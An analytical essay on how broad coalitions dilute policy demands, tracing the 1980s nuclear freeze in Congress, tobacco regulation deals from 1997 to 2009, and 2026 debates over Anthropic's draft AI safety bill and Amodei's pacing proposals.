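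About a third of the American electorate had a chance to vote on the freeze, though counts of the local votes vary. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, counted 28 state and local ballots in November, of which the freeze won 25. Wittner counts 37 cities and counties in addition to the states.

These measures were not binding, and some included added incentives to support them. The New Jersey ballot asked whether the money saved should go to "human needs and tax reduction", according to Macmillan's *Documents 28.2 and 28.3 The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. That offered something to both people who wanted more social spending and people who wanted less government.

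### What the simple wording left open

The campaign never produced an authoritative detailed version of its proposal, as the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* pointed out. Forsberg published her own version in *Scientific American* in November 1982, after many of the endorsements had come in.

The freeze proposal left unanswered how each side would check on the other. Satellites could detect missile deployments and full flight tests, but not what happened inside factories. Earlier treaties had limited launchers instead of warheads partly because launchers are easier to count. Forsberg's demand also covered production, which made it more complete but made compliance much harder to verify. On-site inspections might have helped, but the Soviets had often resisted them. In a television advertisement shown on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, the actor Judd Hirsch addressed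 the problem only by promising that there would be no deal without some means of checking on the Soviets.

Another question was whether the freeze should come before or after arms cuts. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution that put the freeze first. Senators Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, proposed a freeze only after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels. Reagan endorsed the Jackson-Warner version because he thought the Soviets were ahead and he wanted to keep building weapons in the meantime. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that the argument had largely moved from whether to freeze to when to freeze.

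The word "freeze" had therefore become vague enough for the campaign's main opponent to adopt it. The adoption was partly deliberate. James Cicconi, a White House aide, argued in a memo that the administration had to take up the "freeze language" to co-opt any significant part of the movement.

The wording also left open what the United States should do before a deal. A pacifist could assume that supporters of a freeze would oppose new American missiles, while a moderate could support a freeze and still back new missiles until the Soviets signed. Some arms control experts doubted that a freeze would work at all but endorsed it to push Reagan into negotiating.

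### How the demand changed in Congress

Kennedy and Hatfield softened the Call before any opponent amended it. They proposed in their resolution that the two countries "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze". Grassroots activists had expected much more, but the Federation of American Scientists judged the resolution the best freeze bill available and quite similar to a proposal of its own.

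The movement had planned to spend several years building support before it went to Congress. A former aide to Edward Markey, the main House sponsor, said in an interview for WGBH's *Congress under the New Reagan Administration* that Kennedy's sponsorship brought the first major House vote within months. The aide thought this had helped the movement, but said many activists were bitter about it.

On 5 August 1982, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze text with one that put reductions first. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the substitute would have failed. Freeze supporters then claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 seats in the November elections, although the recession probably decided more of those races than nuclear weapons did.

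The House took up the freeze again in March 1983. At first the sponsors held firm. Members rejected attempts to exempt Reagan's build-up and to make the freeze merely an option, as NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported. But the debate ran to 42 hours, and opponents kept offering amendments. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), an entry in a database of congressional votes, shows what the resolution had become by the time it passed on 4 May:

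- Until both countries ratified an agreement, the United States could go on modernising and deploying nuclear weapons.
- The resolution did not stand in the way of a 1979 NATO decision on missiles in Europe.
- A freeze would still let each country replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type.
- The president should ensure that both sides could verify any agreement.

Not all of these clauses diluted the demand. Forsberg's own detailed version would have let both countries replace existing weapons, and it did not cover submarines, which the House also excluded. The verification clauses filled a gap, and the final text was more specific than the Call in some respects.

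Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, proposed the amendment that changed the freeze most. Under his amendment, a freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within "a reasonable, specified period of time". It passed by 221 to 203 (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). Forsberg had wanted a freeze that would last until the two countries agreed on cuts, but the House's version could end because they had failed to agree. Reagan called the amendment "especially welcome", though he still opposed the resolution (Reagan Library, 1983).

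The final vote was 278 to 149, and both sides claimed victory. The House Republican leader, Bob Michel, declared that "the pure 'freeze' has lost" and compared the resolution to 50 pounds of jello, according to MacKay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. The resolution set out objectives for talks that the president would conduct, but it didn't bind him, though members had spent much of the debate arguing about whether it would. It never got through the Senate, where Republicans had a majority, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it if it had.

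### The vote on the MX missile

The MX was a new American missile that could carry ten warheads to different targets. Because Congress had to pay for it, votes on the MX had consequences that votes on the freeze did not.

| Date | Question | Result | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House: put reductions before a freeze? | Yes, 204–202 | A statement of opinion |
| 7 December 1982 | House: delete money to build the MX? | Yes, 245–176 | $988 million |
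| 4 May 1983 | House: pass the amended freeze resolution? | Yes, 278–149 | A statement of opinion |
| 24 May 1983 | House: release money for the MX? | Yes, 239–186 | Development and testing of the missile |
| July 1983 | House: cut money for the first 27 missiles? | No, 220–207 | $2.6 billion |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate: set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment? | Yes, 58–40 | A statement of opinion |

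The vote totals show that more than a quarter of the members who voted for the freeze on 4 May 1983 voted for the MX missile less than three weeks later. That day, 149 members opposed the freeze and at most eight did not vote. Even if all 157 of them voted for the MX on 24 May, the other 82 votes for the missile must have come from freeze supporters.

The votes were consistent, since the amended resolution expressly allowed weapons purchases. Markey's former aide explained that many members saw no problem with buying weapons as long as the Soviets were still building theirs. Activists still regarded voting to buy weapons as a betrayal, and Maar takes it as evidence that Congress supported the freeze more in words than in substance.

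The movement had done better in December 1982. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751* (1982) records that the House removed all $988 million for building the MX missile, five weeks after the referendums. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public*, no one could remember either chamber voting against a nuclear weapon before. The freeze campaign was not the only cause, since senators had objected in March that the administration had not decided where to base the missile. Congress later limited the programme to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted.

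### Did breadth weaken the freeze?

Maar partly blames the movement's growth. He argues that embracing a diverse base and moving from local campaigns into Washington let politicians use the freeze's popularity to win elections and then compromise on its content.

The record supports Maar's point about politicians better than his point about diversity. He gives no example of a church, union or city council asking Congress for a weaker resolution. Most of the people behind the weakening amendments opposed the freeze and, according to the National Academies, wanted to delay the resolution and complicate a simple idea. A coalition of pacifists alone would have faced the same opponents and probably won fewer votes.

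Breadth inside the House did matter. The Levitas amendment got 221 votes, at most 157 of them from members who did not later vote for the resolution. So at least 64 of the resolution's eventual supporters first voted to weaken it. Some may have wanted a resolution that was easier to defend at home, while others may have sincerely thought that a freeze without reductions was a bad idea.

The resolution may not have needed these members' votes. The freeze had lost by two votes in August 1982, before its supporters gained 20 to 30 seats, so a stronger version might have passed narrowly in 1983. But only 203 members opposed the Levitas amendment, while 278 voted for the final resolution. The weaker text probably won some of those votes, much as an open letter can gain signatures by being vague.

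Public support had a similar weakness. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported the freeze and 20% opposed it. According to Markey's aide, polls also showed that people supported Reagan's build-up as long as it did not come at the expense of arms control. A member who voted for both the freeze and the MX may have represented these voters fairly faithfully. If the campaigners had asked people to choose between the freeze and the build-up, their mandate would have been clearer but perhaps smaller.

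At their national conference in December 1983, the campaigners decided to ask Congress to suspend money for testing nuclear warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviets stopped the same activities. This demand covered less than the original freeze, but it was stricter because it would have had the force of law. Members of Congress could no longer support the freeze while voting for the MX missile, so the number of freeze supporters in Congress fell.

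This is the best evidence from the nuclear freeze that a binding demand attracts a narrower coalition. It isn't conclusive, because other events had already strained support. In March 1983, Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that gave people another hope of safety from nuclear war. In September, the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to win support for an agreement with them.

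### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

The movement never got its freeze, but it may have pushed Reagan towards arms control, as Wittner argues. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he began saying in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

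Besides this timing, Wittner relies on officials' later accounts. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told him that the White House saw the freeze as a possible threat in the 1984 election. Wittner also quotes David Gergen, the White House communications director, who recalled that many in the administration saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". That quotation comes from Jeffrey Knopf's 1998 book on how protest affected American arms control policy.

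Maar also cites White House documents from the time, which are harder to dismiss as hindsight. They show that officials worried about who had joined the coalition as well as how many. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the office that dealt with outside groups, warned that the freeze interested "some of our major constituent groups". Another aide thought clergy gave the movement moral weight. Reagan had narrowly won the Catholic vote in 1980, and in late 1982 an anonymous memo writer urged the administration to use abortion to divide Catholics from their bishops over the freeze. A movement of only longtime peace activists would have posed much less of a threat to Reagan's support among his own voters.

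These memos mostly discuss speeches, advertisements and friendly journalists, so they are better evidence that the movement changed what Reagan said than that it changed his negotiating position. Several historians attribute his policy to his own dislike of nuclear weapons. The largest breakthroughs came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, by which time the American movement was fading. Wittner replies that Gorbachev often met Western peace campaigners and was influenced by them. Historians cannot test whether the same breakthroughs would have happened under Gorbachev without the freeze movement, or whether the movement would have had the same effect without bishops.

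In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer explains how a movement's influence on policy can also weaken the movement. People join around demands simple enough to fit on a placard. When officials seem to be dealing with the problem, the demand becomes less urgent and the coalition harder to hold together. Reagan's talks with the Soviets and softer language reassured many people who had marched in 1982, even though military spending kept rising. Markey's former aide likewise called the freeze "a victim of its own success".

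*Coalitions and Political Movements* (Rochon and Meyer, 1997) also treats the freeze as a coalition, and looks for both successes and failures in its attempts to influence laws, treaties and public opinion. Meyer thinks it is too harsh to judge a movement by whether it won its stated demand, because its members want different things and the most radical will always be disappointed. He also distrusts politicians' memoirs, since leaders prefer to take the credit. He looks instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests.

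This method also has a weakness, because if a movement can succeed without getting what it asked for, historians can credit it with almost any later change in the right direction. Meyer and Wittner both think the freeze movement helped revive arms control. They may be right, but this doesn't show that the resolution's wording made any difference. Reagan may have been responding to the million people who demonstrated in New York and to lost Catholic votes, rather than to what the House had said about one-for-one replacement.

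### From missiles to superintelligence

Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence face some of the same problems. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence leaves open what should happen before the prohibition begins and who decides when it can end. An AI company could endorse a ban that lasts until the technology is safe and then argue that it must build more capable models to learn how to make them safe, much as Reagan endorsed a freeze that would follow an arms build-up.

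Private companies, rather than two governments, are trying to build superintelligence. This makes a halt easier in one respect, because Congress can regulate American companies without waiting for the president to negotiate a treaty. But lawmakers who fear losing to China may insist on a mutual halt, and they would then need a way to verify China's compliance. Training an AI model is more like producing a warhead than deploying a missile, since it happens inside buildings and the result can be hidden.

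Congress also had an unusually simple way to stop the MX because it could refuse to fund it. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so cutting public funding would not halt it. Lawmakers would have to pass a ban, define what it covers and have an agency enforce it. They would also have to act against companies with a great deal to lose, whereas a politician can support a ban on a hypothetical technology without stopping any existing project. The nearest equivalent to the MX vote would be a vote on whether a particular company may train its next model.

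## Whether to bring the regulated industry in: tobacco and AI

Few of the politicians who weakened the nuclear freeze stood to lose money from it, but a company that makes a dangerous product does stand to lose money from regulation. Admitting that company to a coalition is therefore different from admitting an ideological opponent. An evangelical pastor and a progressive can accept the same strict rule for different reasons, but a company bound by the rule usually objects to the strictness itself, because stricter rules cost it more.

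Companies also have more to offer than most allies. Once one big firm supports a bill, legislators who fear the industry can vote for it more safely. Firms can fund campaigns too. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, a fund that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in the same year, more than six times as much.

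Expertise is a weaker reason to admit companies to a coalition than it seems. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to American federal agencies. Comments from businesses cited less evidence than other comments of the same length. Companies know things about their unreleased models that no citation would reveal, but campaigners can call for a law requiring companies to disclose this information without inviting them to help write it.

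### Bootleggers and Baptists

The standard warning about alliances with industry comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also wanted the laws because they made more money when their legal competitors had to close.

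Yandle thought industry and labour often want regulators to give them "protection from competition" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2025). Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.2% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would pay half of its revenue. If the start-up closes and its customers bring the large company more than $20 million a year in profit, the large company gains from the rule.

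A company can therefore distort a law by weakening it or by making it hardest on smaller rivals. A weak law protects hardly anyone, but a strict law that entrenches the biggest firms may still prevent accidents, even though the reduced competition hurts customers.

Yandle himself called the theory "novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. As Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* pointed out, it leaves out voters, and a politician may support a popular rule whatever the bootleggers want. Dudley (2018) found in *Bootleggers & Baptists* that the moral arguments that succeed vary a great deal between administrations. The theory also can't be used to judge whether a law is good. Whether closing shops on Sundays is good policy, for example, doesn't depend on what bootleggers earn from it.

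### The tobacco deal that fell apart

By 1997, about 40 American states were suing cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. On 20 June, state attorneys general and the companies announced a settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. In return, they wanted protection from many private lawsuits, which only Congress could give them.

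Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had taken part in the talks, and many other campaigners were furious when they found out. Health groups split into two alliances. ENACT, which included Myers's group, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association, was willing to consider some legal protection for the industry in exchange for a strong public health law. SAVE LIVES, which included the American Lung Association and Public Citizen, rejected any immunity. Both sides wanted less smoking, and their split had little to do with left and right.

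Senator John McCain, a Republican, then turned the deal into a tougher bill. A Senate committee approved it by 19 votes to 1 on 1 April 1998. The companies abandoned it a week later and spent about $40 million on advertisements that attacked it as a tax increase. On 21 May, senators voted 61 to 37 to keep alive an amendment that removed the remaining cap on damages. On 17 June, the bill's supporters got 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

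That November, 46 states settled with the companies without Congress. The other four had already settled for a total of about $40 billion.

| | Proposed settlement, June 1997 | McCain bill in committee, April 1998 | State settlement, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $516 billion | $206 billion |
| FDA authority over tobacco | Yes, with limits on nicotine rules | Yes | No |
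| Penalties if too many young people smoke | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection from private lawsuits | No class actions, no punitive damages for past conduct, annual cap on payments | Annual cap on payments | None |

The state settlement also favored the bootleggers, the big cigarette companies. They could reduce their payments to a state if smaller rivals took some of their market, unless the state made those rivals set money aside for possible future claims. This gave states a reason to raise small cigarette makers' costs, and they passed laws that did so.

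Michael Pertschuk, an anti-tobacco campaigner and former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told this story in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) and thought the movement had wasted an extraordinary opportunity. He criticised Myers for negotiating without enough support from other campaigners, and he criticised those who rejected compromise for treating any concession on liability as a betrayal. Stanton Glantz, a medical researcher and one of the deal's fiercest opponents, thought it would have rescued an industry that was finally losing.

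The order of events weakens Pertschuk's argument. The companies walked out while the McCain bill still capped their damages, so SAVE LIVES can't be solely to blame for driving them away. The bill had also become much more expensive and no longer banned class actions. Perhaps no version would have satisfied the companies, most health groups and 60 senators at once.

Pertschuk was right that the failure did harm. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco under existing law, and Congress did not grant that authority until 2009. But the share of high school students who smoked still fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, partly because cigarette prices rose. The right to sue, which the opponents had fought to keep, produced mixed results. In 2000, a Florida jury awarded smokers $145 billion in punitive damages. Higher courts threw out the award but let thousands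 of smokers use some of the jury's findings in their own cases.

### What Philip Morris got in 2009

Philip Morris, which made about half the cigarettes sold in the United States, later decided to support FDA regulation. Myers negotiated with the company, and the result eventually became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which the Senate passed 79 to 17 in June 2009.

Philip Morris's competitors opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The critics had a point, because restrictions on advertising make it harder to challenge a famous brand, and the act required new products to pass a review while allowing cigarettes already on sale to stay on the market. Under Yandle's theory, we would expect the market leader to support such a bill.

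But the campaigners gained a lot. The act let the FDA set standards for what cigarettes contain and made companies disclose the ingredients. It banned fruit and sweet flavours and misleading words such as "light" and "mild". It also required larger warnings with pictures, although lawsuits kept the pictures off American packs for more than 15 years. Smokers kept their right to sue, so Philip Morris had accepted regulation without the immunity from lawsuits that divided the movement in 1997.

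The concessions have had very different consequences.

| Concession in the 2009 act | What happened later |
|---|---|
| The flavour ban did not cover menthol, though the FDA could ban it later | The FDA's advisers said in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. |
| The FDA could not reduce nicotine to zero | In January 2025, the FDA proposed a limit low enough to make cigarettes minimally addictive or not addictive at all, which the act allows. |
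| The FDA could not raise the minimum age for buying tobacco above 18 | Congress raised it to 21 in 2019. |

The menthol exemption weakened the law the most. Most Black American smokers use menthol cigarettes, and the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network withdrew its support for the bill in 2008 because of the exemption. Congress let the FDA ban menthol instead of banning it along with the other flavours, so the companies could keep selling menthol cigarettes as long as the agency delayed. They would have needed a new law or a court victory to reverse a ban by Congress. Massachusetts and California have since banned sales of menthol cigarettes, which they could do because the act preserved state power over sales.

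The ban on zero-nicotine rules looks just as bad on paper, but it has mattered less so far because the agency can still remove nearly all the nicotine and doesn't need to remove the rest.

Philip Morris's support seems to have helped the campaigners in 2004. A similar bill passed the Senate that year by 78 votes to 15, under a Republican majority, whereas only 57 senators had voted to end debate on the McCain bill. However, the 2004 package also included money for tobacco farmers. By 2009, Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and the bill could have lost 19 of its Senate supporters and still had 60 votes. The campaigners might therefore have been able to include menthol in the flavor ban by then, although nobody can be sure how many senators would have left along with Philip Morris.

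### A treaty that keeps the companies at a distance

The World Health Organization took nearly the opposite approach in its tobacco treaty, which governments adopted in 2003. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. Under these guidelines, officials should meet companies only when necessary to regulate them, and as openly as possible. More than 180 countries and other parties have joined the treaty. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

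Keeping companies out doesn't guarantee a strict text. The treaty requires health warnings to cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a pack, while the American act that Philip Morris supported requires 50%. Some of the governments negotiating the treaty had tobacco interests, including Japan's, which owned about two-thirds of Japan Tobacco at the time. In practice, though, more than 100 countries have put picture warnings on cigarette packs.

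Article 5.3 suits tobacco because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so tobacco companies lose customers with nearly every public health success. Most AI safety rules would still let companies sell models that pass the tests. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence have a more basic conflict with the companies trying to build it, and the organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration kept the industry out of their New Orleans meeting. Campaigners who are willing to negotiate with AI companies could still adopt the treaty's rule about openness.

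### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. AI safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July after publishing their draft on preemption. Anthropic's version was much weaker, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

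Both bills require outside evaluators to check models for catastrophic risks. In Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce but could certify themselves. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. This objection is hard to answer, because although listed companies also pay their own auditors, those auditors need licences. Licensing AI evaluators wouldn't stop Anthropic from releasing a safe model, so the company doesn't seem to need this concession.

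The rules on blocking models caused even more anger. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.

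Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended this by arguing that officials could abuse the power to halt a model and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed that abuse was a danger, and thought the government had already blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model in an ad hoc way. But he wanted officials to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be impossible to undo.

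Both men's worries are reasonable, and a law could address both. For example, it could let the government block a model for two weeks on its own authority but require a court's approval to block it for longer. Anthropic's draft puts nearly all the risk of delay on the public. Under the 2009 tobacco act, by contrast, companies can't sell most new products until they show that the products meet the act's standards.

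As Cimino said, the damage thresholds came from California law, but California uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and report. A threshold for planning and reporting can be a poor one for deciding when the government may intervene, especially if officials must also prove that the danger is imminent.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also objected that the draft required judges to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not require them to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This omission may not matter much, because a court would presumably consider that harm when deciding whether the risk met the threshold. It would still be better to instruct judges to consider both.

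Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI and leave child safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is under existing law. In June, Anthropic told Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The October draft doesn't meet that condition if it replaces a power that states already have with a federal power that officials can rarely use.

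Cimino replied partly with an argument about votes, saying that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing any AI law that doesn't limit regulation at the state or federal level. He also said the preemption wording would change so that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether companies can shut down their models.

The worst omission may be the power to update the rules. According to Hashim, the Department of Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model under Anthropic's draft. Campaigners lost on menthol in 2009, but they got an agency that could reconsider it. If the draft became law and its rules proved too weak, Congress would have to pass another law, and the states could do little in the meantime.

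Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies" for Congress. Cimino added that it didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz was unimpressed by this, since a circulated bill is normally an opening request, and a weak one invites a weaker compromise.

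A single company produced this text, so no coalition diluted it. A Republican and a Democrat had already written a bill that safety advocates considered stronger. In this case, the regulated company's interests, or its guesses about what Congress would accept, appear to have weakened the proposed rules more than an agreement between the parties did.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

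Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for much more. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower frontier development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases.

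These proposals answer some of the objections to the October draft, but they appear in an essay, which can leave out the burden of proof, exceptions and appeals that a bill must contain. Cimino had said that some of the ideas on pacing were too new to turn into legal language. The test will be whether the next bill Anthropic circulates includes these proposals.

Some safety researchers wanted Amodei to go further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then seeking an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Campaigners can expect less support from AI companies for a pause than for almost any other safety rule, because a pause would stop the companies' main business.

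David Sacks criticized the plan from the opposite direction, calling it "regulatory capture". He argued that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell one family of models, but that the rules would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. He had made a similar complaint about the October draft, which classified models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

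Rough arithmetic supports him on the threshold. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10^25. If renting the chip costs $2 an hour, the training run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the price of computing halves, so does that cost. A law that used this threshold alone would cover more and more small companies unless someone could update it. Sacks and the safety advocates should therefore both want an agency with the power to revise the rules, which Anthropic's draft left out.

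The usual reply to Sacks is that small models can also be dangerous, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a good reason to test some small models, but not to give a company that adapts a model to sort invoices the same duties as Anthropic. Lawmakers could limit the most expensive duties to companies with large revenues and require cheaper tests for smaller developers whose models have dangerous capabilities.

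Amodei's waiting period could favour Anthropic in a different way. If every company must wait 75 days between models, the leader keeps its lead. But if the rule covers only the strongest models, rivals just behind can use the 75 days to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. That is a good reason to look closely at which companies the rule covers, but it doesn't prove that the rule is a bad idea. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can match a group's preferences without being a product of capture.

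Sacks thinks Anthropic's proposals would burden too many companies, while the safety advocates thought its October draft would do too little to restrain dangerous models. Both could be right about the draft, since a law can impose a lot of paperwork and still fail to stop a dangerous release.

### Would anything pass without the companies?

The argument for negotiating with companies is that Congress rarely passes strict rules when a rich industry is united against them, as with the McCain bill. But an industry isn't always united. Anthropic and safety groups supported a Massachusetts proposal that would make AI developers hire independent evaluators every four months, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Campaigners can gain from such a split, as they did when Philip Morris broke with its competitors.

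Company support is clearly not enough to get laws passed. Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, but eleven weeks after it appeared, VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed no new laws on the subject. An AI executive's endorsement may even hurt a proposal. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his company.

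Rejecting every compromise also has drawbacks. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that an earlier federal draft offered real safety gains in exchange for preemption, and that safety groups treated the trade as proof of industry capture. He said the advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Trahan did not mention the draft's safety merits. LawAI noted that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill with preemption. If safety groups punish the first Democrat who does, others may not follow. Still, the groups had reason to be wary of trading existing state laws for federal protections that might never pass or might prove weak.

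Companies can also delay a bill they say they want. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were close to proposing a bipartisan bill on advanced AI in the autumn of 2026, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). It is unclear from the report whether Anthropic thought the bill was too strict or too weak. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the text before the public could read it. If the senators published those comments with each draft, voters could see which clauses the companies had asked them to change.

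## Winning converts in the opposing party: climate and criminal justice

Even an AI bill that companies support will normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and neither party usually holds that many seats. Campaigners therefore have to win over politicians whose party is inclined to oppose them, or find a way to pass the bill without their votes. Campaigners for prison reform won over conservatives and got a modest federal law that is still in force. Climate campaigners failed to win over Republicans. In 2022 they got a much larger law through Congress with only Democratic votes, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later.

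### Identity vouching

In *Modeling Facts, Culture, and Cognition in the Gun Debate* (2005), Braman, Kahan and Grimmelmann coined the term "identity vouching" for recruiting public figures from opposing cultural camps to support a policy, so that people in each camp hear about it from someone they already trust. Most people can't check the evidence on gun control for themselves, so they rely on those who share their values, and more data won't settle the argument if it comes from people they don't trust.

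Vouching is the second of three steps. Campaigners first need a policy that each camp can see as affirming its own way of life, and they present their evidence only after the vouching. The paper's example of such a policy is a French law that allowed abortion if a woman declared an emergency, and nobody could review her declaration. Religious traditionalists could see the declaration as a recognition that life is sacred, and their opponents could see the absence of review as respect for women's autonomy.

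A simulation in the same paper illustrates why a few converts may not be enough. It divides 10,000 simulated people into four camps. They gain by agreeing with neighbours in their own camp, and gain twice as much if the shared belief is true. When Braman and colleagues planted 25 believers in the truth among the 2,500 members of a mistaken camp, the truth failed to spread, but it would have spread with 500. These numbers depend entirely on the rules they chose, so the simulation clarifies the argument but doesn't test it.

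Identity vouching differs from the surprise that makes an unlikely endorser persuasive. A surprising endorsement can inform anyone who knows the endorser's usual views, while someone who vouches for a policy mainly persuades people on their own side, and only as long as those people consider them loyal on everything else.

### From Watergate to Texas

In *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, the political scientists Dagan and Teles (2015) used this idea to explain how American conservatives came to support prison reform. Their main example of someone who vouched for reform was Charles Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon who spent seven months in prison after the Watergate scandal. He became a born-again Christian and founded a prison ministry in 1976. Many conservatives thought his concern for prisoners was eccentric, but he opposed abortion and gay rights, so they couldn't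 dismiss him as a liberal.

Pat Nolan, once the Republican leader in the California Assembly, joined Colson after serving 25 months on charges from an FBI sting. He spent years trying to persuade old friends in the conservative movement. One was the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist, who in 1993 had urged conservatives to replace the Cold War with crime as an election issue. Norquist changed his mind partly because of who was asking him to. "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen," he said of the former chairman of the American Conservative Union.

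The group began with causes that appealed to evangelicals, such as prisoners' religious freedom and preventing prison rape. Liberals helped quietly. The Open Society Institute, a left-leaning foundation, ran a left-right coalition supporting the Second Chance Act of 2008, which funds help for released prisoners. It never issued anything in the coalition's name. Dagan told New America that the two sides' cooperation was "kept very discreet to avoid tainting the credibility of the activists".

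The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence did nearly the opposite when they publicised their unusual mix of names. The mix may impress people who trust neither Bannon nor Rice. But if Bannon's followers trust him because he fights people like Rice, signing alongside her could make his endorsement less persuasive to them. On this theory, the Humans First letter was a better use of his name, because nearly all the other signatories came from his own side.

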